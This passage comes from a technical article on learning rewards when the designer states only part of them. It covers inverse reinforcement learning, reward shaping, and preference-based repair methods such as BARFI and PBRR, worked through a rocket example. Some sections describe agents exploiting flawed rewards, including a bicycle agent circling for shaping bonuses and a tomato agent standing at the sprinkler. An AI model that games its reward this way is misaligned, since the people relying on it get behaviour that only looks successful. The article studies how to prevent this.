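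The learner now has $p \ge 2/3$ and $q \ge 3/2$. Every other trip gives an inequality that already follows from these two, so the demonstration doesn't link $p$ to $q$. It fits $p = 10$ and $q = 2$ as well as it fits the true values, 10 and 1,000. With $q = 2$, killing the passenger is a fifth as bad as making them uncomfortable. This is harmless on the original trip, but if the penalty for each turn is 5, the learner chooses the seven-turn trip with six lethal accelerations, because its expected penalty is 47, compared with 60 for the gentle trip.

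A stated exchange rate between injury and death would prevent this. Armstrong also suggests showing the learner good decisions made in unusual circumstances, such as a rocket rushing to deliver medical supplies. If each turn carries a penalty of 30, the expert uses five accelerations of ±2 and arrives in nine turns. Since the expert could have arrived in the same time with two accelerations of ±3, the learner can infer that $2q \ge 5p$. The expert also rejected the ten-turn trip, which finally gives an upper limit, $p \le 15$.

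### What the stated reward contributes

Without a stated reward, the learner would not know the penalty for a turn either. If that penalty is $t$, the demonstration shows only that $t \ge 0$ and $p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}t$. Both penalties could be zero, and doubling them would fit the demonstration equally well. Once the designer specifies that $t = 1$, the all-zero reward is ruled out and $p$ has a definite scale.

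Armstrong gives several reasons to expect this kind of help:

- When there are few trajectories, the stated reward may supply much of the information.
- When several rewards fit the same trajectories, it can help to pick one out, which matters once the learner leaves the environment where it was trained.
- It can stop the learner from fitting noise. If the designer has priced a human life at $5.8 million, the learner can dismiss small inconsistencies in how people seem to price lives, instead of fitting them or averaging them into some other figure.

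The last benefit depends on the designer's stated figure being right, because a learner that treats every departure from it as noise will also ignore good evidence that it is wrong.

All three benefits depend on an assumption about what the designer might have left out. The reader who imagined a hidden bonus of 2 per turn said that the learner needs a prior, an expectation about the unknown features before it sees any behaviour. Without one, the stated reward rules nothing out. In the rocket example, the learner assumes that −1 is the full penalty for a turn and that only accelerations have unknown weights, which is a strong prior even though it contains no probabilities.

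In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. For the rocket, with a perfect expert and a single trip, the learner discards every value of $p$ below 2/3 and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The result depends mostly on the prior. The new average of $p$ is about 10.3 if the prior was uniform between 0 and 20, and about 1.7 if it was exponential with a mean of 1.

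The uniform prior is also biased, because it gives the gentle trip a 97% chance of being optimal before the learner has seen anything. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) identify a similar bias in the common practice of giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, which makes some policies more likely than others. They propose priors that favour no policy in advance.

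Another reader of the first *Goal completion* post compared the inferred penalty to a shadow price. In optimisation, the shadow price of a limit is how much the best result would improve if the limit were relaxed by one unit. Suppose a rule forbidding accelerations of ±2 is relaxed to allow an average of one such acceleration per trip. The rocket can then fly the ten-turn trip one time in three and the gentle trip otherwise, which saves 2/3 of a turn on average. No other mixture saves more, so the shadow price is 2/3, the same as the bound on $p$. A penalty at least that large makes the gentle trip optimal even without the rule.

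A limit that doesn't affect the best plan has a shadow price of zero. On the straight track, the dice fall off the windshield only if the rocket overshoots the station, which a well-flown rocket never does. A higher penalty for losing them wouldn't change the best plan, so the demonstrations don't show whether anyone cares about the dice. The reader suggested that a learner could report the bounds it finds, so that people can say whether the bounds reflect a real constraint or the experts' lack of creativity.

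### The feasible set

The values of $p$ from 2/3 upwards are a small example of a feasible set. Ng and Russell first characterised such sets in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, define the feasible set as all the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. They show that a reward belongs to it exactly when it has the form

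$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]-\zeta(s,a)$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state. The terms containing it are a form of reward shaping and don't affect which policies are optimal. The quantity $\zeta(s,a)$ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. It measures how much worse those other actions are. The expert's behaviour puts no upper limit on it because, as Metelli and colleagues explain, watching an expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal but not how bad the alternatives are. The penalty $p$ has no upper limit for the same reason.

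Most methods for learning rewards pick one member of this set and plan as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the choice is arbitrary and that these methods don't estimate the loss if the choice is wrong. A learner that keeps the whole set can at least check whether its members lead to the same plan. For a station 36 squares away, every $p$ above 2/3 leads to a gentle trip. At 35 squares, values below 1 favour the 11-turn trip and values above 1 favour the gentle one. A learner that keeps the whole set can detect that the demonstration hasn't settled which trip is better, but one that had picked 0.7 could not.

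Metelli and colleagues turn this check into a condition for reusing a reward. Every reward that fits the expert in the old environment must also fit in the new one. The condition fails when moving from 36 squares to 35 but holds when moving from 35 to 36, because a gentle trip over 35 squares would have shown that $p \ge 1$.

Keeping the whole feasible set of rewards is safer only if the set contains the true reward. An expert's mistake or a missing feature can exclude it, and the wrong plan may then score best under every reward that remains. The set can also be hard to compute. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) report in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no earlier algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

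### Narrowing the set by assumption

Assumptions about the structure of the reward can shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations without new data. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*) test two such assumptions on rewards that change over time. Their expert acts partly at random but takes better actions more often, so the frequency of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. These frequencies determine $\zeta$ but leave $V$ free at every time step, so many time-varying rewards still fit.

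The sparsity prior selects the reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and extends a constant reward backwards for as long as that reward can explain the expert's policy. When it no longer can, the algorithm starts a new reward. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

They tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 cells over 50 time steps, with a reward that changed five times. It found all five changes when given the expert's exact policy, but needed 8 million trajectories to find them from demonstrations, which is a lot for such a small grid. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. It never found more changes than there were, so with too little data it inferred rewards that were too simple.

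With the rank prior, the learner looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, and it doesn't need to know the features beforehand. If the rewards at successive times form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. They tested this method on an agent drawn to its home and to water by varying amounts, and recovered both features. They then used the learned reward to plan in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The scores below measure how well each policy predicts optimal behaviour under the true reward, with scores closer to zero being better.

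| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Planned with the reward from the rank prior | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Expert's policy from the original grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Planned with a reward whose weights drift at random | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Planned with a single fixed reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

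The rank prior came close to the true reward in both grids. The fixed reward did worse than reusing the expert's old policy in both, and the drifting reward did worse than that policy in the grid with barriers. A learned reward is supposed to transfer better than a copied policy, but a poor choice of reward from the feasible set can lose that advantage.

Simplicity and caution can also conflict. A common way to find sparse weights is to minimise the sum of their absolute values. In the rocket example, this would correctly give the dice zero weight. But it would also give the smallest penalties that fit the demonstrations, $p = 2/3$ and $q = 3/2$, and a learner with those values would accelerate by 2 if the station were just one square closer.

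## Can reward shaping or an added correction complete a reward?

The rocket's stated reward lacks a term for discomfort, and the obvious remedy is to add one. Designers often add terms to a reward for a different reason, to speed up learning, and this is called reward shaping. A learner rewarded only at the goal has to reach it by luck before it learns anything, so a designer may add a small reward for each step closer. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added terms are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their theorem also shows that those terms cannot supply a value the original reward omitted.

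### The shaping theorem

Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that a policy is optimal for $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal for $R$. To prove it, add up the shaping terms along the first $T$ steps of any trajectory:

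$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. With finitely many states and $\gamma<1$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The learner's actions don't affect its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, is therefore unchanged.

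Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, an extra penalty for losing the rocket's dice doesn't change which policy is best, because a well-flown rocket never loses them.

Without discounting, shaping adds $\Phi(\text{docked})-\Phi(\text{start})$ to the return of every trip that docks. Suppose the designer somehow knows the best true return available from each state and uses it as the potential. The potential is then −12 at the start and 0 at the station, so every trip that docks gains 12.

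| Trip | Stated return | With this potential added | With the discomfort penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, 12 turns | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Nine turns, five accelerations of ±2 | −9 | 3 | −59 |
| Nine turns, eight accelerations of ±2 | −9 | 3 | −89 |

The potential contains everything the expert knows about how good each state is, and the learner still prefers the nine-turn trips. The discomfort penalty subtracts 50 from one of those trips and 80 from the other, although they start and end in the same states. No potential can subtract different amounts from two such trips, so none can express the penalty.

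With discounting, if the rewards stop at the station, the leftover term is $\gamma^T\Phi(\text{docked})$, which depends on the number of turns, $T$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and a potential of 10 at the station, it adds 3.9 to a nine-turn trip and 2.8 to a 12-turn trip, giving the faster trip a hidden bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by requiring a potential of zero in every terminal state.

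### What shaping is good for

A potential can still help a learner find the policy its reward already favours. If the potential is minus the number of turns the fastest trip still needs, each turn on a fastest trip earns −1 + 1 = 0, and each wasted turn earns −1 or less. The learner can then judge a turn by its immediate reward.

Finding that potential exactly requires solving the task first, so designers estimate it. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a grid where each move gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The estimated potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

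The benefit of shaping depends on the learning algorithm. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, cite an earlier result that potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect on Q-learning as changing its starting estimates of the return from each action in each state. They prove that for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. This is again because the shaping terms telescope. From any step onwards, they add up to minus the current state's potential, whichever action the learner takes next.

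### When the added term is not a potential

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that the agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

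Suppose the bicycle moves along a row of states, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so without discounting, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the added reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal, moving back also subtracts 3. The loop then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

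The rocket's discomfort penalty is formally the same kind of term as the bicycle's bonus because both can change which policy is best. A term that supplies an omitted value must be able to do this, so a designer who adds one loses the theorem's guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. The designer then needs another way to tell a good term from a bad one.

### Learning how far to trust an added term

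Gupta and colleagues let the learner adjust the added term. Their method, BARFI, takes the designer's primary reward $r_p$ and an auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ that may be mistaken, and combines them as

$$r_{\text{mix}}=u\,r_p+v\,r_{\text{aux}}+h$$

The weights $u$ and $v$ can vary by state, and $h$ is an additional learned reward that depends on the state and the action. An inner loop trains a policy on $r_{\text{mix}}$. An outer loop scores that policy on $r_p$ alone and adjusts $u$, $v$ and $h$ to raise the score. The outer loop also sets the inner loop's discount factor, with a small penalty for high values. This favours combined rewards that immediately reflect whether an action was good, since a learner with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards.

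The outer loop requires the derivative of the trained policy with respect to the reward. The policy's update is zero at the end of training, and differentiating that condition gives the derivative without a record of the training run.

The table compares average scores on two standard control problems. CartPole scores go up to 500 and MountainCar scores up to 1.

| Method | CartPole, helpful bonus | CartPole, harmful bonus | MountainCar, helpful bonus | MountainCar, bonus for speed |
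|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding the two rewards | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping formula applied to the bonus | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of these bonuses depend on the action as well as the state, so the theorem does not cover them and the last row does not contradict it. If the agent takes a good action twice in succession and earns a bonus $b$ each time, the formula gives $\gamma b-b$, which is negative, so it penalises the behaviour the designer meant to encourage.

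In a grid with rewards of 100 for reaching the goal and a misleading 50 for entering the central cell, BARFI learned to penalise entering that cell.

For a partially specified reward, however, the outer loop applies the wrong test, because it judges the auxiliary reward as if the stated reward were complete. Suppose the rocket's designer guesses the omitted part exactly and adds −10 per uncomfortable acceleration as the auxiliary reward. The nine-turn trips score higher under the stated reward, so BARFI's outer loop would scale the penalty down until it was below 1/2, where those trips also score higher under the combined reward. BARFI would therefore discard the correct penalty. Later methods judge the added term by human preferences instead.

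### What behaviour cannot reveal

Potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so watching an optimal expert cannot show whether the expert's reward includes shaping. Skalse and colleagues generalise this argument by treating a source of data as a function $f$ from rewards to data. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish the two rewards. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the reward, such as planning, if all the rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.

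An expert who acts partly at random also reveals how much worse each inferior action is. Even then, $V$ in the last section's feasible set can be any function of the state. Replacing one $V$ with another is potential-based shaping, so the learner can't determine that part of the reward from any number of demonstrations.

Skalse and colleagues describe another change of this kind, which they call S′-redistribution. When an action can lead to several states, only the average reward over those states affects the expected return, so the rewards for individual outcomes can change as long as their average stays the same. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

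Stating part of the reward does not remove this ambiguity, because the omitted part can contain a potential of its own. If the rocket's potential is twice its velocity, the shaping terms are +2 for each unit of forward acceleration and −2 for each unit of braking, as long as the velocity doesn't wrap around. Every trip starts and ends at rest, so the terms cancel, and a learner could conclude that the experts enjoy accelerating and dislike braking.

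This mistake is harmless until the physics changes. Suppose the learner has recorded the extra reward as a function of the state and the action, and the rocket then faces a steady pull that takes 1 off its velocity every turn. Staying still requires an acceleration of +1 each turn, which earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the learner would hover at the start forever. If it had recorded the same reward as a function of the velocity before and after each turn, hovering would earn nothing extra and the terms would still cancel. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards to depend on the next state for a related reason. They show that this reveals structure that is hidden when rewards depend only on states and actions.

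Comparisons between whole trajectories also can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it. If two trajectories start in the same state, shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change.

### Corrections learned from preferences

A learned correction keeps the stated reward and adds a function $g$, which the learner fits to human feedback. It could fit $g$ to demonstrations, as some work on constraints does, but the methods here use preferences. A person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual model of the person's choice, the Bradley–Terry model, is

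$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2))}}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. Equal returns give even odds, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, apply this to robots. They start from a prior reward, which can be a designer's rough guess, a formula written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. A neural network then learns a correction between −1 and 1 to add to it. In an ablation on two simulated tasks, robots trained on the prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%.

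The prior reward also helped when some labels were wrong. With 10% wrong labels in a button-pressing task, a method that learned a correction to a hand-written reward succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16% for a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. With 15% wrong labels, the success rates were 46% and 2.3%.

Most of these labels came from a script with access to the true reward. In one experiment, though, five volunteers supplied a total of 400 preferences for opening a window, and the method with the correction again learned faster than the one without a prior. The limit of 1 on the correction suits small errors, but the rocket's discomfort penalty is ten times the penalty for a turn, so the designer would have to scale the stated reward down first.

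### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study stated rewards that lead to very bad policies. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), writes the true reward as

$$r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

Here $g$ stands for the omitted part, and the hope is that it has to differ from zero on only a few transitions. PBRR also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

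1. Train a policy on the stated reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Sample trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference on every pair that contains one trajectory from each.
4. Refit $g$ to all the preferences collected so far.

To fit $g$, PBRR first sorts the pairs into two groups. $D^+$ contains those that the original stated reward ranks as the person does, and $D^-$ contains the others. It then minimises

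$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the discounted total of the correction along a trajectory.

The first term is the standard preference loss, which is small when the corrected reward makes the person's choices likely. In the rocket example, the stated reward is 3 higher for the nine-turn trip than for the gentle one, but the person prefers the gentle trip. The correction has to close that gap, but it could do so by raising the reward for the gentle trip or by lowering it for the nine-turn trip.

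The third term resolves this by penalising any correction to the preferred trajectory, so $g$ lowers the fast trip's reward. That is the right choice whenever the stated reward is too optimistic, meaning that it never gives a transition less than its true reward. The rocket's stated reward is too optimistic in this sense because it omits only penalties.

The second term keeps $g$ near zero where the stated reward already ranks a pair correctly, which can be a mistake. For example, the person and the stated reward both rank the nine-turn trip with eight uncomfortable accelerations above a gentle trip that takes 100 turns. The term therefore pulls the nine-turn trip's correction towards zero, although the stated reward omits −80 of that trip's true reward of −89. PBRR limits this error by setting both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in $D^+$, so their influence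 fades as $D^+$ grows.

A preference for the gentle trip also doesn't show which of the fast trip's nine transitions made it worse. The learner has to infer this from many comparisons or from how its network generalises.

### Why compare with a reference policy?

A learner that compares only its own trajectories may never learn what they leave out. One of the test tasks is a small grid where the agent should water tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The agent trained with Residual Reward Models headed for the sprinkler. The preferred trajectories among its own watered more of the tomatoes on the way there, so it learned to value those few tomatoes and never explored the top half of the grid. The reference policy waters a different subset, so comparisons with its trajectories provide new information about the reward.

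Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also construct a one-step choice between $n$ options where the stated reward overrates a single bad option. PBRR compares that option with the reference policy's choice, lowers its reward and switches to the best option after one preference. Comparing options at random takes $n/2$ preferences on average.

In a second example, the method stops improving although a better option exists. The learner's choice is better than the reference policy's, the stated reward also ranks it higher, and the loss discourages any further change.

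### The guarantees

PBRR's main theorem concerns regret, which is the total true return lost over $T$ rounds by trying policies other than the best one. It assumes that:

- the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of $d$ known features
- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model
- the weights have length at most $W$ and each trajectory's feature vector has length at most $B$, with both limits known
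- the learner knows the environment's transition rule.

Under these assumptions, with high probability,

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\tilde O\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W+\kappa\sqrt d+BW\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. A second theorem gives the same dependence on $T$ when the transition rule is unknown, with extra terms for the number of states and actions.

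The constant $C_1\ge1$ appears in a cautious version of the algorithm. This version compares the learner's policy with the reference policy only when that comparison is nearly as informative as the best available one. Otherwise, it compares the two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain.

The bound matches, up to constants, an earlier bound for a method that learns the whole reward from preferences. It therefore does not get tighter when the stated reward is good, and the evidence for repairing a reward rather than learning it from scratch comes only from the experiments.

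The constant $\kappa$ measures how flat the preference curve can get, and it grows roughly as $e^{BW}$. The rocket's true returns reach −89, so $BW$ is at least 89 and $\kappa$ exceeds $10^{38}$. When one trip is so much worse than another, everyone picks the better one, and their choices contain almost no information about how much worse the other is.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the cautious version on three random six-state environments. Regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$ over the second half of training. To get this result, they had to make the algorithm far more confident than the theorem allows, because at the theorem's setting it would never have ruled out a policy.

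The main experiments use $C_1=0$, which always compares the learned policy with the reference policy, so the regret bound does not apply to them. Another theorem covers this setting and shows that once the learned policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds because the last round compared those two policies and the corrected reward agrees with every preference. The theorem requires noiseless preferences that depend on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behavior. The experiments sampled noisy preferences from differences in return, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions either.

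### Results on four tasks

Three of the tasks come from the simulations of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described earlier. The glucose task swaps the two rewards, so the stated reward is now the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health.

| Task | Fault in the stated reward | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
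| Glucose control | Counts cost instead of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic control | Counts average speed instead of commute time | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing at the sprinkler | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds of preferences, PBRR had a higher true return than every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic control, it tied with learning the whole reward from preferences. The other alternatives included Residual Reward Models and training on the stated reward while staying close to the reference policy. With nine random seeds per method, no alternative did significantly better than PBRR at any point after the first round. PBRR eventually beat its reference policy on all four tasks.

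The ablations suggest that the loss and the reference policy both matter:

- With only the standard preference loss, returns were lower and less stable on all four tasks. Removing just one of the two extra terms did harm only in the pandemic and glucose tasks.
- Giving Residual Reward Models the new loss did not make it as efficient as PBRR, except in traffic control.
- An untrained, random reference policy worked about as well as the original one. What seems to matter is that it goes to different places, and it need not perform well.
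- When the stated reward was a random neural network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task. The stated reward has to contain some information about what people want.

PBRR also repaired stated rewards that were too pessimistic, though on the tomato task this took more preferences.

### Limits of the repair

The simulator, not people, supplied all of PBRR's preferences. It computed each trajectory's true return and sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that enough labels from human experts would have cost too much. A single round of the pandemic task needs 6,241 judgements about 158 trajectories, each 192 steps long (see the table). On the tomato task, slightly noisier labels made no difference, but performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise parameter. With that change, a pair that had been labelled correctly 90%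 of the time would be labelled correctly 75% of the time.

A repaired reward may also fail when policies train on it for longer than they did during the repair. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did well in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. Longer training maintained or improved the results in traffic and pandemic control, but performance in the glucose task eventually declined. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies only for as long as policies were trained during the repair. The preferences covered only trajectories from the earlier policies, and a policy that trains for longer can presumably find transitions where the corrected reward is still wrong.

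## How much more do demonstrations across many tasks reveal?

When the time penalty is 1 per turn, the expert's 12-turn trip shows only that the penalty for an uncomfortable acceleration, $p$, is at least 2/3. Repeating the trip reveals nothing more about $p$, but changing the stated reward can. Suppose the cargo is urgent and the designer raises the time penalty to 16 per turn. The expert now takes the ten-turn trip with three accelerations of ±2, which is the best choice only if $p$ is between 8 and 10.7. When the time penalty is 14 per turn, the expert goes back to the gentler 12-turn trip, so $p$ must be at least 9.3. The learner now knows $p$ to within about 7% of its true value, 10.

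Amin and colleagues study the general form of this setting. They split the reward into a known reward $R$ for each task and an unknown reward $\theta_\star$ that the person brings to all of them, such as courtesy in the parking example. For the rocket, $R$ is the penalty per turn and $\theta_\star$ is the passenger's discomfort.

### What one task leaves open

Demonstrations from a single task never identify $\theta_\star$, because infinitely many rewards make the same behaviour optimal in that task. For example, a courteous driver and an inconsiderate one may park the same way on a street with plenty of room.

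The learner doesn't need the exact $\theta_\star$, however. Amin and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state. In this setting, two candidates for $\theta_\star$ give the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. Amin and colleagues prove this in two steps:

- Adding a constant to every state's reward raises the value of every policy equally, so the best policies stay the same.
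- If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by more than a constant, some task separates them. Set $R=-\theta'$. Under $\theta'$ the total reward is then zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. Under $\theta$, some state $j$ is worth more than some state $i$. If the agent can either stay in $i$ forever or move to $j$ and remain there, staying is now a mistake.

A learner that knows $\theta_\star$ up to a constant can therefore plan correctly for any task.

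### When the learner chooses the tasks

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find $\theta_\star$ by binary search. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at 0 and assume all other rewards lie between −1 and 1. They use a single environment with two actions. In every state except the reference state, the agent can stay or move to the reference state, which it can never leave.

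Staying in state $s$ earns $\theta_\star(s)+R(s)$ on every step, and leaving earns nothing. If the person stays, $\theta_\star(s)$ is at least $-R(s)$, and if the person leaves, it is at most $-R(s)$. The learner sets $R(s)$ so that each choice halves the remaining range of possible values for $\theta_\star(s)$. For a state with $\theta_\star(s)=0.3$, the search runs as follows.

| Task | $R(s)$ | The person | Remaining range for $\theta_\star(s)$ |
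|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The midpoint of the final range is 0.3125. After $n$ demonstrations the midpoint is off by at most $2^{-n}$, so four demonstrations are enough for an error of 0.1 and ten for 0.001. In general the learner needs $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ demonstrations for an error of $\varepsilon$. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, because the learner searches all of them at once.

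The number of demonstrations looks so small partly because each one reveals what the person would do from every state. With 10,000 states, four demonstrations contain almost 40,000 choices. The learner also needs the freedom to set any reward in an artificial environment. Amin and Singh's earlier paper has a slightly more complex proof for a learner that can change only the environment, with $R$ always zero.

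### When the tasks arrive in any order

A learner that is already in use cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore allow the tasks to arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the optimal policy. Otherwise the learner receives no feedback.

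A vector $x$ represents each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each of $d$ states, so the policy's value is $(\theta_\star+R)\cdot x$. Suitably scaled features can replace the states. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for $\theta_\star$:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every reward vector with entries between −1 and 1.
2. When a task arrives, take the ellipsoid's centre $c$ as the estimate of $\theta_\star$ and propose the policy $x$ that is optimal for $c+R$.
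3. If the person is satisfied, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If the person demonstrates a better policy $x^\star$, keep only the half of the ellipsoid where $(\theta-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)\ge 0$.
5. Replace that half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and wait for the next task.

The cut in step 4 never removes $\theta_\star$. After a mistake, $(\theta_\star+R)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon$, because the person's policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$. But $(c+R)\cdot(x^\star-x)\le 0$, because the learner thought its own policy was at least as good. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

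$$(\theta_\star-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon$$

The number of mistakes is limited because the ellipsoid shrinks with each one but cannot shrink forever. Each mistake multiplies its volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, a loss of at least 4.4% when $d=10$. It starts as a ball of radius $\sqrt d$. A cut can only remove candidates that differ from $\theta_\star$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in some entry, so the ellipsoid always contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$. Comparing the two volumes gives at most

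$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, however many tasks arrive. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about 1,065. With 10,000 states and no shorter list of features, it is about 1.7 billion.

Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. Their proof draws each entry of $\theta_\star$ at random and uses tasks that each depend on one entry. An adversary sets $R$ so that the learner's best guess about that entry is little better than chance. The answer then halves the range of possible values for that entry and reveals nothing about the others. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the full proof guarantees an average of at least five mistakes, far below 1,065.

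The binary search takes four demonstrations to teach the learner $\theta_\star$. The ellipsoid bound of 1,065 instead limits the learner's mistakes, meaning the poor policies it chooses, and the learner may never find out what $\theta_\star$ is. If every task is the same parking space, for example, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes while knowing almost nothing about courtesy elsewhere. The estimate is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta_\star$ in every entry only when no possible task could produce another mistake.

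Amin and colleagues also consider a fixed environment in which the learner can choose only $R$. The rocket's designer was in this position when varying the penalty per turn. Varying $R$ works if the available policies differ enough in every direction of the reward. If they all agree in some direction, no choice of $R$ reveals that part of $\theta_\star$. For a rocket capped at ±2, the penalty for death is one such part.

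### Better bounds for the same problem

Researchers in optimisation study a closely related problem, in which a learner watches someone choose the best option from a changing set of options and infers the weights behind the choices. A known task reward can be treated as one more feature whose weight is known. They usually measure regret, the total value lost over $T$ tasks. Gollapudi and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, achieved regret of order $d\log T$ with algorithms that repeatedly cut away candidate weights, much as the ellipsoid algorithm does, but their method gets slower as the tasks accumulate. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, achieved the same rate with a fixed amount of computation per task. They also proved that regret of order $d$ is unavoidable.

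Each mistake, as Amin and colleagues define it, adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the regret, so a bound on regret also limits the number of mistakes to order $d\log T/\varepsilon$. This bound grows more slowly with $d$ than the ellipsoid bound, but it grows faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks and keeps rising with the number of tasks.

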